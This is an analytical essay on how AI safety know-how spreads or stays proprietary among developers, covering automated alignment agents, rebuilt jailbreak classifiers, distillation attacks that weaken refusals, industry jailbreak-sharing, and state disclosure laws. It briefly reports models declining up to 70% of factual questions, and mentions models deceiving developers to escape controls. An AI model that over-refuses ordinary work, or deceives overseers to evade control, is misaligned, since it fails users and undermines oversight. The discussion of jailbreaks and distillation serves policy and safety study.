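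The agents relied heavily on published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one known approach, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. The agents automate the work of finding a published method and adapting it to a particular model. That work is a large part of absorptive capacity, the barrier with the greatest weight in Szulanski's survey, so a company with a small safety team may gain more from such agents than one with a large team. The agents do not give a company access to its rivals' unpublished work.

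Agents of this kind also need a score that measures their progress. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults have no benchmark, and that some faults may appear only after days of work, which makes each experiment slow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people have to judge the results, the research could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor their supervisors notice. The developer would then be confident in an unsafe model.

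*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better. It used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, there is no sign yet that models with better general abilities are better at judging proposals.

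The weakness also appears outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work that human researchers went on to do. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field was pursuing, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, because a whole field can overlook a good idea. But expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals lower, and gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

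Human judgement of safety proposals is also unreliable. In the work behind TASTE, researchers at first agreed with each other only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement reached 68% among the preferences they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues measured this between researchers from different discussions, so it does not just reflect people giving way to their discussion partners. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views about whether a technique would work. Part of the rise came from setting aside the less confident answers, but the result suggests that experts can put some of this judgement into words when a colleague presses them. A company that recorded such discussions could use them to train new staff, and perhaps its models, though a competitor could then copy the recordings.

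## How rivals copy without the developer's help

A rival that hires none of the developer's staff can still read what the developer publishes, download free tools and train on answers from the developer's model. How much it can copy this way depends partly on what the developer holds back.

### What companies hold back

Accounts of unpublished safety research are anecdotal, and most date from 2025. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said papers faced a growing number of hurdles to approval, especially if they raised a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee recalled that one large safety team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers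 about generative AI. Former staff told the newspaper that the company was wary of research that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers said they were largely free to publish but had to weigh the time publishing took against other work.

These few people, most of them anonymous, can't tell us which company withholds the most. But findings that nobody has had time to write up are not closely guarded, and the second former OpenAI employee said breakthroughs tend to spread informally. That probably helps rivals in the same city more than rivals in China.

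*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to check common safety claims. For example, to rerun a test in which a model refused 94% of harmful prompts, an outsider would need the prompts, the marking instructions and the exact version of the model. The researchers believe that even when companies publish results, they often withhold the prompts and almost never release the reward model, which grades answers during training. They did not count how often this happens, but they cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average of only 40 points out of 100. A rival can therefore find out how well another company's model did without being able to reuse the test or the training behind it.

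### Rebuilding published methods

Outsiders have rebuilt several safety methods from published descriptions, sometimes very cheaply. The closest copy of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which the American company Astroware AI and an Indian university released about a year and a half after Anthropic's first paper. Its developers wrote 46 rules with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, language models wrote harmful prompts and harmless ones that used the same alarming words with a different intent. The resulting dataset has about 1.26 million records, including translations into more than 40 languages.

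Training the smaller version, which has 0.8 billion weights, took eight hours on two H100 chips, or $48 at $3 an hour per chip. Generating and translating the data probably cost more. The smaller version averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, higher than any of the eight open classifiers it was compared with. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers reviewed many of the errors and blamed most of the apparent misses on bad benchmark labels, such as one that marks a request for a joke about men as harmful. They may be right, but they used their own rules to decide what counts as harmful.

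HaloGuard still lacks much of what Anthropic has. It checks only prompts, whereas Anthropic now scores the prompt and the answer together. Its good benchmark scores also don't show that it would withstand weeks of work by paid attackers. HaloGuard's developers also had to discover some pitfalls themselves. When they translated only the harmful examples, the classifier learned to treat any text in a non-Latin script as harmful, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence.

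OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering, took even fewer resources to imitate. OpenAI's version relied on proprietary data. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote substitute rules based on the public usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. DeepSeek's R1 model then reasoned about the relevant rules and answered each request, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the results. Only 2,368 got full marks, and the researchers kept a varied set of 1,000. Training a model with 8 billion weights on this set took 45 minutes on eight workstation graphics cards.

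They applied it to models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives the average share of safe answers on four tests, then the average score on five reasoning tests.

| Model family | Original developer's chat model | Distilled from R1 | Distilled, then trained on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 81.6% / 16.1% | 35.8% / 44.2% | 90.3% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 80.7% / 44.9% | 45.4% / 60.4% | 93.3% / 57.4% |
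| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.0% / 27.4% | 55.7% / 56.3% | 94.6% / 55.2% |

Training on a thousand examples made the distilled models safer on these tests than the original developers' chat models, with little loss of reasoning ability. But the tests reward refusal, so they don't show how many harmless requests the models refused. Wang and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning stage that OpenAI used, and they needed R1 to supply the reasoning. Other open versions of the method also get their reasoning from another model, according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

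### A public constitution with a partly private recipe

Anthropic has published the text it trains Claude to follow, but only part of its training method. The basic method has been public since 2022, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains its two parts. First, a model answers a question, checks the answer against written principles and revises it. The revised answer becomes a training example. Second, a model picks which of two answers better fits a randomly chosen principle, and its choices replace human ratings in later training.

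Anthropic and other companies also train a model's character, meaning its persona and values. *Open Character Training* (2025) was the first open version of this. It gave three open models 11 personas and released the code and weights. These personas were more stable than ones created by prompting or steering, but a stable persona can still be unsafe.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to turn it into training data. The model drafted stories from the full text and wrote responses with the relevant section in its instructions, then rewrote and scored the results.

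In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers used a longer training sequence on an open model. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing a constitution's rules, then on questions where those rules applied, keeping only answers consistent with them. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution. They didn't grade the model's reasoning, following advice OpenAI published in 2025. So the lesson of Google's accidental penalty was already public when Google described its run.

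Both teams used Claude to write or judge their examples, so they borrowed some of Anthropic's safety training along with its published methods. A competitor might not be able to do the same openly. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that AI companies generally accept distillation for research but not for building competing models. A competitor could use its own model as the judge, but that model might interpret the same sentence of the constitution differently. The competitor would also have to guess how Anthropic combines this training with the rest of its training, and could check the guess only by comparing the finished models.

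### Free classifiers and tests

Some of the best content classifiers are free. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers that comes in three sizes, covers 119 languages and is licensed for commercial use. Like Anthropic's first output classifier, one version checks an answer token by token as the model writes it.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 open and proprietary systems on the same tests. The largest Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate in the comparison, with no false alarms. It also caught 95.8% of harmful answers, while OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, caught 95.4%. Qwen3Guard was about eight times faster than GPT-5.2.

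Those tests included only clear-cut cases. This may explain why the same classifier did so badly on Young's new prompts, many of which presented harmful requests as research or business. The perfect score on false alarms is also limited evidence, because the test had only 300 harmless requests. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such requests would still flag none of the 300 about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. A 1% error rate would be twenty times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's system flagged.

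The specialised systems had more trouble with jailbreaks. Every dedicated jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 82% of them. General-purpose models did better. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks with 15.9% false alarms, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2%. A rival that can accept a slower check can therefore get close to the best proprietary result on jailbreaks with a free model.

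But Waibl and colleagues could not test Anthropic's classifiers, because Anthropic uses them only with its own models. Free classifiers compete well with products anyone can buy, but this is weaker evidence about how they compare with safeguards that frontier developers build for themselves.

OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for safety classification, without a default policy. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a competing classifier, therefore had to write a policy before testing them. Anthropic, by contrast, has published its constitution but not all the training that makes a model follow it.

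The free testing tools are useful but incomplete. Waibl and colleagues released their testing software and, under controlled access, four datasets. One dataset applies 13 jailbreak techniques to 720 requests, producing about 6,400 prompts. The collection leaves out attacks spread over several messages, attacks tuned to a particular model by automated search, and tasks in which a model operates tools. A frontier developer has to test for all of these. There is also no shared contest to measure how much more a company's private tests catch.

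Waibl and colleagues also published a lesson that many teams would otherwise have to learn from their own mistakes. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored a suspicious 97%, and they realised that another Mistral model had written the synthetic test prompts. After they had a different model paraphrase the prompts, the score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

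### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation starts with access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. The rival next writes thousands of variations on prompts for the skill it wants. It collects the answers, sometimes asking the model to spell out the reasoning behind them, and keeps the good ones. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict each answer token by token by minimising

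$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the next token. A rival can also have the stronger model grade the student's answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

The sum covers only the prompts the rival chose to send. If they are all about coding, nothing in this training rewards the student for refusing to help with a weapon. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists the skills that several companies extracted, including legal work and mathematics, and safe behaviour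 isn't among them.

Neither source is neutral. The advisory mistakenly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, but the announcement includes no tests of those models. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, thinks it is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, and points out that it can't reproduce a whole model.

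Distillation has also become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that part of the change is restricted access to Claude's reasoning. The estimate is early, and Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects.

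### Whether safe behaviour comes along

The models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 show what can happen when a developer copies a model mainly for its abilities. Before Wang and colleagues retrained them, the three in the table gave safe answers only 36% to 56% of the time. They came from base models that had not received their original developers' safety training, so distillation had failed to make them safe rather than undone earlier safety training.

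Training a student model on another model's answers can also weaken refusals the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this across several model families, even when the copied answers came from harmless tasks. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a Llama model trained on a medical model's answers gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 23 before training. The medical model had little safety to pass on, since it failed on 33 of the prompts itself, but the student still did worse than the model it copied.

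Models distilled from a reasoning model can be safer than ordinary chat models in some ways and less safe in others. In one privacy test in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), the distilled models leaked information about 50% of the time, against 97% for the chat models. But they gave stereotyped answers more often, 10.5% of the time against 4.9%.

A rival could instead try to copy the refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open models on its answers. On a separate test, jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. But after training, their success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% against Google's Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% against Qwen3-8B. The rise for a Llama model,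 from 12.5% to 13.9%, could easily be chance. All three models also got worse at school mathematics.

Part of the problem was that about a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of a sensitive subject rather than flat refusals. The student models may have learned to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed these borderline answers from the training data, two of the models became safer than they had been before this training.

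STAR-1 also used distillation, with much better results. Wang and colleagues gave the teacher model explicit rules, copied its reasoning as well as its answers, and kept only about one example in 40. Their student models also started out less safe than Zhang's, which already resisted most jailbreaks. These results suggest that a rival can copy safe behaviour if it asks the teacher for it and selects examples carefully, but should not expect it as a by-product. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore have the unwelcome side effect of making safe behaviour harder to copy, because it withholds the material that seemed to help most in STAR-1.

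Even a successful transfer may make the student less capable. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that safety examples from an unrelated model made a small DeepSeek model safer, but that a small Qwen model trained the same way lost 22.6 points on reasoning. *SafeSteer* (2026) steered a teacher until it refused almost everything, including harmless requests, and the student became safer without picking up the excessive refusals. But steering requires access to the teacher's activations, which a rival doesn't have. Most of these experiments used small models, and several trained only a small set of added weights, so a frontier developer with more data might do better.

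Ordinary distillation can't copy an external classifier, because the classifier isn't part of the model that writes the answers. A student model that imitated Claude perfectly would therefore be as vulnerable to jailbreaks as Claude is without its classifiers. A rival could send borderline prompts, note which ones Anthropic blocks and train its own classifier on the results. But it would have to send thousands of suspicious requests about weapons, which would probably get its account banned. It would also still need its own monitoring and a threshold suited to its users.

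### From easiest to hardest to copy

The ranking below assumes a competent rival with money but few users, and no help from the developer.

| Rank | Carrier | How a rival gets it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published rules and open classifiers | Downloads them | Qwen3Guard matched the best systems on clear-cut content |
| 2 | Methods and short lessons | Reads about them and rebuilds | Under a day of training for STAR-1 and the smaller HaloGuard |
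| 3 | Ordinary training examples | Has models write them | Sangfor made about 4,000 in roughly five hours |
| 4 | Probes and steering vectors | Trains new ones on its own model | Tsatsos needed only a few hundred labelled prompts |
| 5 | Another model's safe behaviour | Distils it | Worked in STAR-1, backfired for Zhang and colleagues |
| 6 | Red-team findings | Pays people to attack its own system | 1,736 hours of attacks for one serious flaw in Anthropic's latest system |
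| 7 | Experienced judgement and the internal tools that go with it | Hires people and rebuilds the tools | Collins found nobody who had built the laser from papers alone |
| 8 | Logs of real misuse and thresholds tuned on them | Wins customers and waits | Sangfor's updates depended on threats its customers had met |

The evidence is strongest for the first four, where outsiders have made working copies or the work took only hours. It is much weaker for staff and internal tools, where the best study is about lasers. Toner's account of how training secrets spread suggests some of what experienced people know belongs near the top of the list. These secrets may be only a sentence or two long, and researchers often carry them in their heads to a new employer. AI agents may also take over more of the work that now needs experienced people.

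Distilled behaviour is hard to rank because it is easy to try but unreliable. Neither a rival nor I should take one successful recipe as proof that it works at the frontier, so I rank it below tools that a company can rebuild.

User logs come last only because this rival has few users. A company that already serves hundreds of millions of people has its own logs and would probably find experienced staff harder to get.

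## Sharing by agreement and disclosure by law

A rival working alone has to rediscover jailbreaks that other companies already know about. Six American companies now privately share some of the jailbreaks they know about, and three American states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose some of their safety practices. The sharing and the laws spread attack records and written summaries, but very little of the data, tuning and judgement that rivals find hardest to copy.

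### Pooling jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, after working with lawyers on its scope for about a year. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as details of people trying to steal or tamper with a model; and findings about dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons.

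Members exchange working material as well as warnings. By February 2026 they had shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets for prompts whose purpose could be either harmless or dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all limited to safety and security. One is generating synthetic training data to fix known safety gaps. A member could therefore take a jailbreak shared by a competitor, have a model write thousands of variations, and train its own classifier on them, much as Anthropic did with its own red-team prompts.

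The agreement should make red-team findings much easier for members to get. It helps less with thresholds, which also depend on ordinary conversations that the agreement doesn't cover. Each member also has to find out which shared jailbreaks work against its own model.

It is hard to tell how much the members share. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, found the details of implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since described the kinds of material exchanged and reported "concrete safety and security improvements", but has given no figures, such as the number of jailbreaks shared.

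Companies outside the Forum get none of this material. They include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and every start-up, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

### Testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too readily helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests.

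Each company learned about faults that its own tests might have missed. Each also learned roughly what the other tests for, which is part of the judgement that usually stays with experienced staff. But a result showing that a model is too compliant doesn't include the training examples that would fix the problem. Anthropic also warned that its researchers knew their own models better, so the comparisons were inexact.

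The exercise was narrow because both companies tested released models, so customers were already exposed to any faults. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attention from regulators. Commercial secrecy could explain the choice equally well. At about the same time, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

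### A standards body without a regulator

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Later that month, The Information reported that the three companies planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. According to the late-September reports, the body was still a plan and had no chief executive.

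The fullest description of the planned AI safety organization's work is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It reports that the organization would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the organization should run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment at first.

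Common standards would make jailbreaks easier to exchange. But anyone reading the standards would learn only what the drafters managed to write down, and the reported plan would not require members to hand over data or tools.

The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers to belong. A developer that disliked a ruling from the new body could leave, unless a law or its customers required membership. Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers had not been settled.

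### The antitrust worry

Antitrust law makes companies nervous about all these arrangements. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Courts weighing an exchange of jailbreaks this way would probably allow it. An agreement to delay a dangerous model is much riskier, because it restricts what the companies sell.

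The law's vagueness may deter companies more than its limits do. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to Just Security, company lawyers can't easily clear a researcher to call a counterpart at another company, and formal requests for official advice often take months. The article quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, who said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole told a House subcommittee that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export controls (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

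Antitrust law may not be the main obstacle. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks under existing law. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). A company that would rather not help its competitors can also blame legal risk. The Just Security article was written by people who developed an earlier proposal for an exemption, and they accept that rivalry limits cooperation too.

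Still, the uncertainty does seem to matter for the more ambitious kinds of cooperation. Two senators, one from each party, proposed a remedy in July 2026. The bill by Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies exchange "information or assistance" about six kinds of risk without breaking antitrust law:

- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where it significantly threatens national security
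- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

The bill defines assistance to include software, hardware, data and personnel, so it would cover almost every way of sharing know-how, including lending an experienced red-teamer.

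The conditions require companies to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. At most an insubstantial part of the action may serve any other purpose. A company that receives help must have internal controls to limit other uses. If sued, the companies must prove that they met the conditions. Companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before jointly delaying or limiting a model, though they can exchange information without notice. The government could still stop an exchange that was likely to increase the risks overall.

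The exclusive-purpose condition could exclude some of the most useful know-how. Help with tuning its classifiers would give a rival a better product as well as a safer model, and a court might decide that the product improvement was more than insubstantial. Jailbreak records would fit the exemption much more easily. The six risks also leave out many everyday harms, such as bad advice to people in distress.

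The bill would allow companies to share but not require it. Google supports it, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Claims Journal reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. If an exemption becomes law and companies share little more than before, that would be good evidence that rivalry was the larger obstacle.

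### What state laws make developers show

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence and lets public bodies check it.

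Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides when a model needs more protection, and secures the model's weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

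A rival can read the frameworks and summaries, but they are no more detailed than the system cards that companies already published. A developer can comply by explaining that it uses classifiers and tests them against expert attackers, without releasing the training examples, the attacks or the threshold.

Rivals learn even less from the incident reports. The law mostly requires developers to report death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers don't have to report a jailbreak that a red-teamer finds before release, or one that a customer uses without causing serious harm. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined information.

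SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, which describes the know-how a rival would most like to copy. The exception therefore preserves the reward for developing a safeguard, but it also means that rivals can't learn how to reproduce the safeguard from the published documents.

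New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows them to redact trade secrets. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline should help officials respond, but it is less helpful for learning, because a company may still be working out what went wrong three days after an incident.

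Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company follows its own framework, which a reader of the published version can't do. Audits may become common sooner. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

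Auditors who work for several developers will learn a lot about which practices work. They can't pass on confidential details, but they may ask better questions at one company because of what they saw at another. This could spread some of the judgement that published reports leave out, though companies may try to prevent it by insisting on separate audit teams.

### A report without its best evidence

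A public report may contain little of the evidence that an outside evaluator has seen. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used internal Anthropic data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this material could accelerate other developers.

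The assessment was about the speed of research, so it isn't direct evidence of how much Anthropic would redact from an account of its safety methods. Anthropic has published a lot about its classifiers, and helping a rival block bioweapons requests hurts Anthropic commercially less than helping a rival build stronger models. But some safety work also makes models more capable, and a company could withhold that work on commercial grounds.

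METR's access was still useful to the public. METR reported that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could hardly have discovered themselves. Outside access can therefore make a company's claims more trustworthy without making its methods easier to copy. A law meant to help weaker developers catch up would need a separate way to get the methods to them.

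### How nuclear operators learned from each other

Companies in the American nuclear industry have shared safety know-how for more than 40 years. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. They recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

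The utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It circulates reports of accidents and near misses and sends teams to inspect each plant. Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who spend about two weeks watching people work and asking questions. These visitors can notice bad habits that the plant's own staff no longer see, and can take good practices back to their own plants. The inspections resemble the visits that helped physicists build lasers much more than they resemble anything in SB 53.

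American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Reliability is only a rough measure of safety, and the improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

Utilities had strong reasons to cooperate. They believed that another bad accident at any plant could close every plant, and most sold electricity in areas where they had no competitors, so they would not lose customers by helping another plant. INPO kept its findings confidential, which made staff more willing to talk. It also graded the plants and told chief executives how their peers had done, and the industry's insurer charged less for plants with good grades.

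Even so, INPO needed a regulator's backing. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

AI companies compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose by helping each other. They may also doubt that one company's accident would shut down the others. A peer-review scheme for AI could reduce the competitive risk by using recently retired staff as reviewers, or by limiting visits to safeguards and incident response. It would still need a penalty for developers that ignored the findings, and the planned standards body doesn't yet have one.

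### Whether forced sharing would reduce the supply

Developers might produce less safety know-how if a law made them give it to competitors. A compulsory pool of red-team findings, for example, could discourage red-teaming. None of the three state laws requires this kind of sharing, and their trade-secret exceptions let developers keep most of the reward for producing the know-how.

Suppose six developers join such a pool. One large developer finds 100 weaknesses a year and the other five find 5 each, with no overlap, and 30% of the weaknesses found in one model also affect each of the others. The large developer then learns of 7.5 more weaknesses in its own model, and each small developer learns of 36. The large developer would gain little from the pool and lose part of its lead. A small developer might decide to stop red-teaming, since its own work provides only 5 of the 41 weaknesses it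 knows about.

Developers in the pool would still have reasons to look for weaknesses. In this example, 70% of one model's flaws are absent from any given competitor's model, so a developer that stopped looking would miss many of its own. Developers also want to fix dangerous flaws before customers exploit them, whether or not competitors learn about them afterwards. The incentive should therefore fall only slightly for incidents and attacks that a company discovers while running its service. It would fall more for expensive work that a company could easily leave to others, such as hiring biologists to write training examples.

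A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing a finding exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. Self-driving car companies were similarly reluctant to share crash data that raised questions about legal fault. A law could reduce this problem by barring regulators from using material in the pool as evidence against the company that contributed it, while still punishing companies that hide serious harm.

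Payment would address the objection more directly. Anthropic's red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours finding one serious vulnerability in its latest classifiers, which would cost about $87,000 at $50 an hour. If five competitors each paid $20,000 for a finding like that, the finder would recover its costs and each buyer would save most of the cost of finding it alone. Buyers would still face Arrow's problem of pricing information they haven't seen. A neutral body could avoid this by testing the jailbreak on each member's model and charging only the companies whose models it broke.

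## Whether hard-to-copy know-how makes safety pay

A developer that no law forces to share its safety know-how, and that rivals struggle to copy, may be able to make money from it. The optimistic argument runs like this:

- Rivals can't copy the know-how, or can copy it only slowly and at high cost.
- Customers can tell which developer's models are safer.
- Customers choose the safer models or pay more for them.
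- The developer earns back what it spends on safety, so it spends more.

If all this is true, developers have a good reason to do safety research, even though Arrow expected competing firms to do too little research of any kind. The claim about copying is fairly well supported, but the claims about customers are much weaker. Even a developer whose customers care about safety has little financial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

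### How long a lead lasts

Manufacturers relied on being hard to copy long before AI companies did. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated how well various methods protected the advantage gained from an innovation. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

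| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Being first | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Learning faster from experience | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents | 3.52 | 4.33 |

Secrecy protected new processes better than patents did, but not new products, probably because a firm can hide how it makes something more easily than what it sells. Some safety know-how is likewise easier to hide than the rest. A rival can test which prompts a model refuses, but can't see the developer's monitoring system or its library of past attacks.

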